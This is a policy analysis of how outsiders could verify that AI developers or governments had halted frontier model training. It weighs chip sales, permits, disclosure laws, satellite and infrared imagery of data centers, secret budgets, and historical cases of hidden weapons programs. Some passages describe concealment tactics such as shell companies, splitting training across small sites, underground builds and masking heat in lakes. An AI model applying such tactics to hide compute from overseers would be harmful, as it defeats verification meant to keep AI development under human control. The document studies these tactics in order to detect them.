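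An industry-wide stop to construction would show up much more clearly in Nvidia's accounts. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by all makers has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If Nvidia's sales suddenly stopped growing, investors would notice at once, but they might not know why, since a shortage of memory chips or electricity could have the same effect. If only one developer stopped, other customers would probably buy its share of the chips.

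Chips also go into use some time after they are sold. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between six weeks and six months from when Nvidia records the revenue. A developer that halted in January could still receive chips in June that its cloud provider had bought the previous year. An observer who saw the delivery might wrongly conclude that the halt was not real.

Cloud companies' accounts have similar gaps. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appeared in those suppliers' filings only as part of much bigger totals. A smaller one with SpaceX was easier to see, because SpaceX's prospectus recorded it at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. How much a contract matters to a supplier's investors depends on the size of the supplier as well as the contract, so outsiders could learn more about the smaller deal.

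A fall in one supplier's sales to Anthropic would not show that Anthropic was doing less work, because the work might have moved, for example from Amazon's data centers to Google's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that divides its work among different kinds of chips and several cloud providers.

Suppliers can see far more than they publish. Anthropic warned its investors that cloud providers, which also compete with it, may gain insight into its computing needs. A provider can measure a customer's hourly use of chips and electricity, and may notice a change within days. Contracts normally keep this data confidential. A government that wanted early warning of a broken promise would learn much more from access to these private records than from better quarterly accounts.

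Customs records can reveal some shipments that suppliers don't disclose. US authorities release manifests for cargo that arrives by sea, and commercial databases make them searchable. But high-value electronics often travel by air, and a US appeals court ruled in 2020 that the disclosure law doesn't cover aircraft manifests. Smugglers also avoid filing accurate paperwork.

### Permits, power contracts and people

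A data center needs permission to build, a connection to the grid and, usually, backup generators. The permits for these often become public long before any chips arrive. They can reveal a site's planned size, and air-quality permits may list every generator. But the applicant is often a shell company, and the permits may not name the eventual tenant.

Permits describe what an operator has asked to do, which may differ from what it does. In 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 gas turbines at its data center in Memphis, but an environmental group's aerial photographs showed 35 at the site. Someone relying on the application alone would have underestimated the site's power supply by more than half. Observers can catch some discrepancies by checking permits against satellite images.

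Evidence about staff arrives much faster. A company can take down its advertisements for training engineers on the day it announces a halt. But this evidence is weak, because removing an advertisement is easy and the company can still hire privately. A company that has really stopped training may also leave old advertisements online, or keep hiring the same kind of engineers to run inference.

Some employment records are harder to fake. Large US employers must generally give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and states publish many of these notices. Employers hiring foreign specialists on H-1B visas must first file an application with the Labor Department, which publishes the job titles, workplaces and wages every quarter. If a company dismissed the staff who train its models, outsiders would probably learn of it within weeks. But these records might not change if the company moved those staff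 to safety research or customer products, which is the preferred outcome in most proposals for a slowdown.

Departing employees may reveal things that no form records. A secret that hundreds of people share is difficult to keep for long in a company whose staff regularly leave for competitors. What former employees say is probably the best commercial evidence for exposing a fake halt, although it arrives unpredictably.

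### Safety disclosures required by law

Newer laws require companies to disclose information about AI development itself, but mostly about its risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

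These summaries could help someone check a halt, because they cover models the public has never seen. But they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 also does not require developers to report starting or stopping a training run. It does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A false announcement of a halt might break that rule, but the fine would be unlikely to deter a developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

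New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A halt without an incident would give a developer no new reason to report.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of training itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a thirtieth of the amount in the trillion-parameter example. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model crosses that threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the compute used for training, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these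 duties since August 2026.

If every large developer halted, notifications should stop within a few months. The public would not see this directly, because the Act provides for a published list of models but not for publication of each notice. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. A developer could argue that the Act does not cover a model that never leaves its research laboratory, and the Act plainly excludes AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

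Most information about companies' automated research therefore remains private. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the "vast majority" of it falls under no disclosure requirement. They describe two bills before the US Congress that would help. The FRONTIER Act would require periodic confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that show, unprompted, an ability to automate AI research. Fist and colleagues would prefer companies to publish voluntarily how far they have automated their research, and would reserve legal duties for risk management and incidents. That may be a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it would leave outsiders without the facts they would most need to check whether companies had halted automated research.

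### Combining the records

Because each record shows so little, some people have suggested combining them, as governments do to fight money laundering. Such a system would link company ownership, equipment imports, public contracts, building permits, electricity use, water use and job advertisements. It would look for patterns that only appear when the records are combined. For example, a newly formed company with no website might lease a warehouse while a related firm orders industrial cooling equipment and a third advertises for data center technicians.

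This could help to find unknown sites, and much of the data is already public or for sale. But to help detect money laundering, American banks must identify their customers and report suspicious activity and cash transactions above $10,000. Without similar duties for chip sellers and cloud providers, a system based on public records would miss the most useful information. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that was much closer to the duties of banks. It would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models.

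False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose five of 1,000 industrial sites secretly housed forbidden AI projects. A system that flagged four of the five, and only 5% of the innocent sites, would produce about 54 alarms, of which only four, or about 7%, would be correct. The system might still be useful, because investigators can check 54 sites more easily than 1,000, but a single alarm would not justify accusing a rival.

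The combined records are also not independent, because one convincing shell company could put the same false name on the import records, lease and electricity account. A government can go further by ordering its own agencies to alter or withhold records. The system would work best against a company that was careless or had to deal with many honest suppliers, and worst against a state that owned the land, the power plant and the chips.

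## Data centers, power and heat as seen from outside

Private and state-run data centers both need cooling, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A site with 100,000 H100s has to shed up to about 150 megawatts of heat. A government can keep such a site out of every public register, but satellites can often photograph its building, power supply and cooling equipment.

### What is visible from above

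Large AI data centers look much like warehouses, so analysts identify them by the equipment around them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features to look for together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which lowers the voltage of power from the grid. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two sites.

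Not every site shows all these features. Chinese operators and some in the Gulf often put substations inside buildings. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

Satellite photographs show construction better than operation. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent, and their ten-meter resolution is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Sharper commercial images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, show individual fans. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may even see where the rows of servers will stand. Once the building is finished, there may be little to see except parked cars, and photographs don't show how fast the fans are turning.

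These images would therefore be most useful for checking a promise to stop building. For example, they showed that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, though they could not show why. One stalled site is weak evidence of a halt because delays are common. Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that nearly 40% of US projects due that year were more than three months late. A simultaneous stop at all of a developer's sites would be much stronger evidence.

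### From fans to chips

Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much computing a site can support:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Work out the "IT power", meaning the power available to the computing equipment.
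4. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, and convert the result to H100-equivalents.

The formulas for the last two steps are:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and networking overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally estimates the power of the whole facility by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

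One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates that together they can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost the same cooling capacity. The towers have to handle all the heat from the computing equipment and some from the rest of the building, so the IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power for the whole site. At that ratio of H100-equivalents to IT power, this building would hold between 147,000 and 177,000.

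Few estimates can be checked this closely. In theory, the true cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same figures, so the comparison was not fully independent. Epoch AI also estimates that true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate 80% of the time, so an estimate of 150 megawatts implies a range of 107 to 210 megawatts.

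Other evidence can narrow the range of power estimates. Epoch AI settled on a total of 147 megawatts per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after finding six sources whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

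The type of chip also matters a great deal, as figures from Epoch AI and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* show.

| Site | Main type of chip | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
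| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much AI computing as a megawatt at Horinger. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from when the building opened and which chips the owner had at the time. An analyst who doesn't know the owner can't do this, and could make a larger error guessing the chip type than measuring the cooling.

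### What companies had claimed

Epoch AI's public database of data centers began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that these sites held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The database now covers 99 sites and an estimated 46% of global AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. Together, the sites can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Much of the compute that Epoch AI hasn't mapped may sit in smaller or foreign data centers that nobody has tried to conceal.

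Images have exposed several misleading claims by companies. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said its 100-megawatt site in Ajman would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." By August the company had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

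The other site in the study is Colossus, the data center in Memphis where activists photographed 35 gas turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, which suggests that xAI had removed the rest. The study also found a third substation there and estimated its capacity at 150 megawatts, because it was about the same size as one whose capacity was known. An announcement by the local utility gives the same figure. The estimate based on the site's cooling equipment was much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts when the published capacity was 300.

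In January 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at the site, despite claims that it had a gigawatt of capacity. Those claims were premature, but Colossus 2 has since passed a gigawatt.

Khazna and xAI had reasons to exaggerate their progress. A company secretly breaking a halt would want to understate what it had built, and would probably take more trouble to hide it. These cases show that outsiders can detect exaggerated claims, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders could detect a violation that a company was carefully hiding.

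### Heat and electricity

Infrared images can show whether a finished site is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released an image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters across. SatVu (2025) said it showed activity in near real time, including the cooling systems and substations. Such images can also show whether all or only part of a facility is operating, according to DataCentreNews UK. But the Rockdale site belongs to a bitcoin mining company and uses 700 megawatts (*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*), more than most AI data centers, so even a very large heat signature doesn't prove that a site is used for AI.

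Infrared imagery can reveal activity before anyone announces it. ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* reports that SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, recorded a Cuban refinery operating before its restart was publicly known. But commercial coverage is limited. ESA's *About HotSat-1* records that the company's first satellite operated only from June to December 2023, and HotSat-2 did not launch until March 2026. Each image covers about 16 square kilometers, according to SatVu, so photographing all of China once would take about 600,000 images. The satellite is therefore much better suited to checking a known site than to searching for an unknown one. Governments may have better infrared satellites, but they keep the details secret.

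If a developer promised to switch off its chips, infrared images of a cold cooling system would be good evidence that it had done so. Infrared images could not verify a promise to stop only training, since the chips might still be running inference.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a site's energy consumption to estimate how many operations its chips have performed. Outsiders might get the data from measuring devices or by spying on the grid operator. The paper describes this as plausible but "unproven in practice", and warns that a state could put a data center inside a power plant to disguise its consumption. Without consumption data, observers have to rely on the site's power capacity. Data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, so assuming full use would overestimate consumption by 25% to 67%.

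### One large site or many small ones

Outside observation works less well when a developer spreads training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers. Each center would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. The survey estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Splitting the work might cost, say, 30% more, which a determined government could afford.

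More efficient chips make the problem worse. If computing per watt keeps improving by about 1.6 times a year, as the survey estimates, the same amount of computing will need only a quarter of the power after three years.

The survey rates the feasibility of both visual and infrared satellite monitoring as "High" and estimates that it would take less than a year to set up. "High" means only that the authors know of no major technological hurdle, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also doubt that satellites could tell AI data centers from others. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and they recommend tracking chips from the factory onward.

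Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about infrared because they think the heat from large computing facilities is hard to mask. They still list ways to evade detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

The disagreement is partly about size. MIRI's survey accepts that searching for data centers may work if the forbidden ones hold more than 50,000 chips. Hiding a project as large as Colossus 2 would take about 295 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents each, and every additional site increases the risk of a leak. A small project is therefore much easier to hide than one that tries to match the largest companies.

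Images of these sites don't show which model the chips are training, and it is often unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". Inspections or sensors inside the building could reveal more, but they require the owner's consent.

### Two identical buildings

Comparing two hypothetical, identical data centers, each with 100,000 H100s and 120 megawatts of IT power, isolates the effect of ownership. A listed company leases one in an American industrial park, and the other is inside a military base. Both have the same fans and give off the same heat, so an analyst with a clear image of each would estimate the same IT power.

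| What an outsider needs to know | Leased by a listed company | Inside a military base |
|---|---|---|
| That the site exists | Permits, lenders and local news, often before construction starts | Images of the base, or a leak |
| How much power it has | Images, checked against permits and the utility's statements | Usually images alone |
| Which chips it holds | The company's known purchases | Mostly guesswork |
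| Why it is secretive | Unusual secrecy attracts attention | Guards and secrecy are normal |
| What the chips are doing | Not visible from outside | Not visible from outside |

A company's site is much easier to find than a secret military one. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, its analysts searched images of the area and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret military site would probably have no such news report to start from. But foreign intelligence services already know where many bases are and photograph them regularly, so a large new substation might attract more attention at a base than in an industrial park full of them.

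Ownership also affects the estimate of computing power. If outsiders know that the company bought H100s and their estimate of the IT power is within a factor of 1.4, they will put the site at between 71,000 and 140,000 H100-equivalents. At the base, they might have to consider every type of chip in the earlier table, which widens the range to between 41,000 and 198,000.

Companies also reveal information that armed forces would keep secret, and an officer who posted it would probably be punished. For example, 404 Media quotes a note in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running at one site, based partly on how the turbines looked and partly on Elon Musk's posts.

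Even if outsiders find an AI data center on a military base, they may not be able to tell what it is for. Armed forces need large computers, backup power and guards for other purposes too, and satellite images of Beijing Military City, a huge compound near the capital, can't show what work will be done inside. A government can also refuse visitors on grounds of military secrecy, whether or not it is hiding forbidden training. MIRI's survey therefore advises against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities. However, if a company and a government both promised to switch off their chips completely, infrared images could check the two sites about equally well, provided someone had found the one on the base.

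## How states hide programs, and what still shows

A company can require its staff and suppliers to keep a secret, but a government can also imprison those who reveal it and exempt the project from the permits and filings that outsiders use to track companies.

### Secret budgets

A black budget is government spending whose purpose, and sometimes amount, is secret. In the United States, much of this money goes to two intelligence programs. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for activities that serve several agencies, such as satellite imagery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program pays for work that mainly serves the armed forces. Since 2007, the law has required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI, to publish the national program's total within 30 days after each fiscal year ends.

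| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, approved by Congress | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026, requested | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The first two rows come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*. The third combines ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) with the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. (The US defense department now calls itself the Department of War.)

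Congress gave the Military Intelligence Program $30.9 billion for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The request for 2027 is 62% higher. The department explained it only as "aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War" and said all other details would stay classified. The extra $19.1 billion would buy more than 600,000 H100s at 2024 prices, but an outsider can't tell from the total whether the money is for chips, satellites or something else.

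Knowing a country's total intelligence budget doesn't help much with guessing each agency's share. The US government had been publishing its total for six years when, in 2013, the Washington Post published sections of a secret budget summary leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The CIA had requested $14.7 billion, far more than outsiders had estimated.

Neither program covers secret weapons projects outside intelligence. The armed services pay for those, sometimes through a budget line labeled "classified programs" that shows the amount. Congress puts details in classified annexes, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's public document on 2026 defense spending refers to them.

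China publishes much less. Each year it announces a single defense figure, 1.78 trillion yuan (about $245 billion) for 2025, without the thousands of pages of detail that accompany the American budget. A 2019 Chinese government paper divided the spending into personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment, but only up to 2017. China publishes no total for intelligence spending. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated that real defense spending was 40% to 90% above the announced figure, or between $330 billion and $450 billion. The Pentagon has an interest in a high number, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate for that year, $314 billion, was also well above the announced figure. The Pentagon's range is $120 billion wide, more than the published American intelligence budget for 2025, so an AI project costing several billion dollars could easily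 go unnoticed within it.

### Special access, secret contracts, fronts and closed land

An American official with a security clearance can normally see secrets up to the level of that clearance if the job requires it. A special access program also requires someone to approve each person individually. The government admits that some of these programs exist and keeps only the details secret, while it keeps the existence of others secret too. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress and inform only a handful of senior members.

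These rules can hide large projects for a long time. The Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before acknowledging it in 1988. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, began work in 1961. The government did not admit that it existed until 1992, although journalists had been writing about it since the 1970s.

Secret programs still have to buy things. The Pentagon announces most large contracts and enters them in a public database, but it can omit classified ones or describe them in a few words. If a purchase is too big to hide, a front organization can give it an innocent explanation. In the early 1990s the National Reconnaissance Office built a headquarters in Virginia for more than $300 million and passed it off as offices for Rockwell, an aerospace company. Even some of the senators who oversaw the agency said they hadn't known the full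 cost. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship disguised as a seabed mining vessel owned by the businessman Howard Hughes. Reporters exposed the cover story within a year. A government could similarly hide an AI project, without needing a military base, by renting an ordinary commercial data center through a company with no visible connection to the state.

Closed land keeps away neighbors, local inspectors and journalists. The United States has tested secret aircraft at Groom Lake in Nevada since 1955. In 1995 it closed nearby hills where people had been watching the base, and President Clinton exempted the site from environmental rules that would have forced it to disclose classified information. Activists found xAI's extra turbines in Memphis by comparing a permit with aerial photographs, but at a base like Groom Lake they would have had no permit to read and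 no right to fly overhead.

### An AI strategy with a classified annex

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a January 9 memorandum. The memorandum lists seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for managing battles and another to give leading commercial models to the department's three million staff. In it, the department promises "substantial resources" for computing and orders faster work on "special initiatives outlined in classified annexes".

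The public part of the strategy describes a government that buys frontier models rather than training them. The department wants suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are investing in AI. It would need this less if it had a better model of its own. But a small group could be training models under one of the annexes while everyone else used commercial products, and most of the officials carrying out the public strategy wouldn't know. The annexes may equally be about drones or code-breaking.

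A Chinese analyst who read the memorandum would learn that the United States has secret AI projects, but not how many there are, what they cost or whether any of them trains models. The memorandum also shows that written records exist, because the department's AI office must rank its projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. If the two countries ever agreed on inspections, these reports would be an obvious request.

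### Losses that contractors have to report

Many secret American programs depend on publicly traded companies, which must tell investors about large losses even when the work is classified. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported losses of about $2 billion on two classified programs in 2024, with $555 million on one in its aeronautics division and $1.41 billion on one in its missile division. In the second quarter of 2025, the company recorded another $950 million loss on the aeronautics program, bringing that program's losses to $1.5 billion in 18 months.

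Lockheed didn't identify either program, but it had to explain the losses. The aeronautics program has a fixed-price incentive contract and involves "highly complex design and systems integration". Breaking Defense's *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses* describes the product as an aircraft. Defence Connect's *What’s in the box?!* reports that the program had trouble with design, integration and testing, and that Lockheed had significantly revised its schedule. In Montalbano's *Lockheed takes $950M loss on classified program in second quarter* (2025), the chief executive calls the program "critical", which suggests that nobody planned to cancel it.

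The missile division's loss is more useful as an example of how outsiders might judge a halt. The government was paying Lockheed's costs for the first phase and could then order several more at fixed prices. Lockheed expected to lose money on each of these later phases, and had to record the losses once it thought the orders were probable. It recorded about $100 million early in 2024 for the first order, and about $1.3 billion at the end of the year, when it concluded that the government would probably place them all. Investors therefore learned that a secret program was likely to go ahead in full, although they didn't know what it was making.

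This kind of evidence depends on something going wrong. A profitable secret program of the same size would have disappeared into Lockheed's $71 billion of annual sales. A government laboratory that used its own staff would publish no such accounts, and Chinese rules let listed arms companies omit or blur financial information that would reveal secrets. (A later section deals with AI companies that take on classified work.)

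### How long hidden sites stayed hidden

Past searches for nuclear and missile sites give some idea of how long a large project can stay hidden. The construction start dates are approximate.

| Site | Building began | Exposed | Time hidden from the public | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz uranium enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | One to two years | An exiled opposition group |
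| Fordow uranium enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007, perhaps after earlier tunneling | September 2009 | Two to three years | Western intelligence agencies |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | Bombed September 2007, publicly identified April 2008 | Six to seven years | Photographs from inside |
| Yumen missile silos, China | March 2020 | June 2021 | 15 months | Commercial satellite images |
| Hami missile silos, China | March 2021 | July 2021 | Under five months | Commercial satellite images |

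The Chinese silos were the easiest to find. Independent researchers discovered the fields at Yumen and Hami, and a US Air Force research institute later reported a third. The three fields have about 320 silos. Builders had covered the holes with inflatable domes, but the domes formed a regular grid, and analysts had already seen similar ones at a missile training site. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese bases increasingly follow standard layouts, which makes them easier to recognize, and that China has barely acknowledged the fields but has not denied building them. American intelligence agencies may have known about the silos earlier without disclosing it.

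The silos' contents are much harder to determine. Kristensen and colleagues put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, close to the Pentagon's figure, but they reach that total only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to the new silos. Governments worried about a hidden program can easily overestimate it, and Kristensen and colleagues describe some earlier forecasts that failed badly. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 count was in the low 200s.

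In Iran and Syria, the main difficulty was also working out what the sites were for. The exiles who exposed Natanz described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel, and outside analysts later used commercial images to work out that it would enrich uranium. Fordow was inside a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base, and Western agencies watched it for years before their governments announced it. In Syria, builders hid the reactor's shape behind false walls and a false roof and laid its cooling pipes underground. American analysts had noticed the building but didn't understand what it was. Photographs that Israel obtained in 2007 confirmed that it was a reactor, but American intelligence officials still had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

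The table includes only sites that someone found, so it probably understates how long projects stay hidden. Even the delays it lists would be too long to enforce a halt in AI training. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need three months to train the trillion-parameter model described earlier, which is less time than it took to find even the silos at Hami.

As the Syrian case shows, a source with inside access can provide information that images don't show. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues that such sources will become more important. He thinks that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, and that some might talk to a foreign government because they fear what they are building. But an officer without training in AI may not recognize which technical details matter. Cameras and AI pattern recognition are also making secret meetings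 more dangerous, especially in countries with heavy surveillance. Human sources also sometimes lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the American government repeated his claim publicly. Mulligan warns that AI now makes it easy to keep producing plausible false reports and forged documents to support them. A single informant's account of a secret training run would therefore be a poor reason to abandon an agreement, though it would justify looking for other evidence.

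### Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a vast military complex southwest of Beijing, sometimes called Beijing Military City. Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025) puts its area at about six square kilometers, based on commercial satellite images. According to AsiaNews (2025), major work began in mid-2024 with deep holes, which military experts thought were for bunkers to protect China's leaders in a war. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that experts expect the complex to replace an existing command center in the Western Hills.

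In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, suggests a second purpose for the site. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Webster argues that the command center would explain the guards and the digging, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and calls his review preliminary and non-specialist.

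Webster shows that the site could hold an AI campus, but gives little reason to think that it does. He compares its roughly 1,500 acres with a "~92 acre" Meta campus in Louisiana, but the 92 acres seem to be the floor area of Meta's buildings, which stand on more than 2,000 acres. He also argues that training works best at one huge site. But if splitting a run among 20 smaller sites adds only about 30% to the cost, as in an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey, a government that cared about secrecy might prefer to split it. A command center would also have guards, bunkers and cranes, so seeing them should hardly change anyone's estimate that the site is an AI campus.

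Electricity would be much better evidence. If the campus used Huawei chips like those at Horinger, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 megawatts for the computing equipment and 250 to 290 megawatts in total. A headquarters would probably need only tens of megawatts. Analysts could look for new high-voltage lines or a power plant, as well as the usual substations and generators.

The lake may be less useful as a disguise than Webster suggests. A lake with a surface of one square kilometer that absorbed 250 megawatts would receive 250 watts per square meter, more than the average sunlight in Beijing. The water would warm noticeably and might not freeze in January when nearby lakes did. Infrared satellites could detect this every winter.

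Suppose an analyst is initially 5% confident that the site holds a campus of this size, and that these checks would reveal a real campus 70% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. (All three numbers are invented.) If the checks found nothing, the analyst's confidence should fall to about 1.7%. If they found something, it should rise to only 27%, because a command center might have a large power supply for other reasons. Webster points out that China would try to conceal a covert program, which is a reason to lower the 70%. But finding nothing would still be evidence against a campus unless concealment were certain to work.

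To get much beyond 27%, analysts would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of chip deliveries, the transfer of known AI engineers to the site, or photographs from inside. Ruling out a small project would be even harder, because a cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would need only about ten megawatts for its computing equipment and could look from outside like the computers that any military headquarters has.

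## Past state weapons programs that stopped or claimed to have stopped

Governments have often had to judge from outside whether a rival had given up a weapons program. The table compares six cases. In the first three, a state had held back, but its rivals either didn't notice or didn't believe it.

| Case | What had really happened | What rivals believed | How long they were wrong | What ended the error |
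|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, atomic bomb | The army cut back the work in December 1941, and no full bomb effort followed | Germany might be two years ahead | Nearly three years | Captured papers, November 1944 |
| Soviet Union, long-range missiles | It deployed four launchers of its first type | It would soon have hundreds | About three years | Satellite photographs, 1961 |
| Iraq, banned weapons | It destroyed its stocks in 1991 | It still had some and was making more | About 12 years | Invasion and a search, 2003 to 2004 |
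| Soviet Union, biological weapons | It expanded a program it had promised to end | Some suspected cheating, but few guessed the scale | About 17 years | A defector, 1989 |
| South Africa, atomic bombs | It dismantled six bombs in 1990 and 1991 | It might still have a weapons program | About two years | Its own disclosure, then inspections, 1993 |
| Germany, arms banned in 1919 | Its firms kept developing them abroad | Germany had largely disarmed | Up to 13 years | Leaks from 1926, open rearmament in 1935 |

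### Germany's decision against a full bomb effort

The German army took over most of the country's uranium research in September 1939. On December 5, 1941, with the advance on Moscow stalling, its research chief told the institutes that the work had to be certain to have an application "in the foreseeable future", according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020). Eleven days later the army decided to cut its funding sharply and give up control of the project. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not make a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* argues that this famous meeting only confirmed the earlier decision. Physics Today's *The Elusive Truth of Farm Hall* explains that German officials and scientists thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win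 quickly.

That same month, the US Army began organizing what became the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists believed Germany was up to two years ahead. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), they assumed, unless they knew otherwise, that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them. A lack of German publications would not have reassured them, since American physicists had also stopped publishing on fission.

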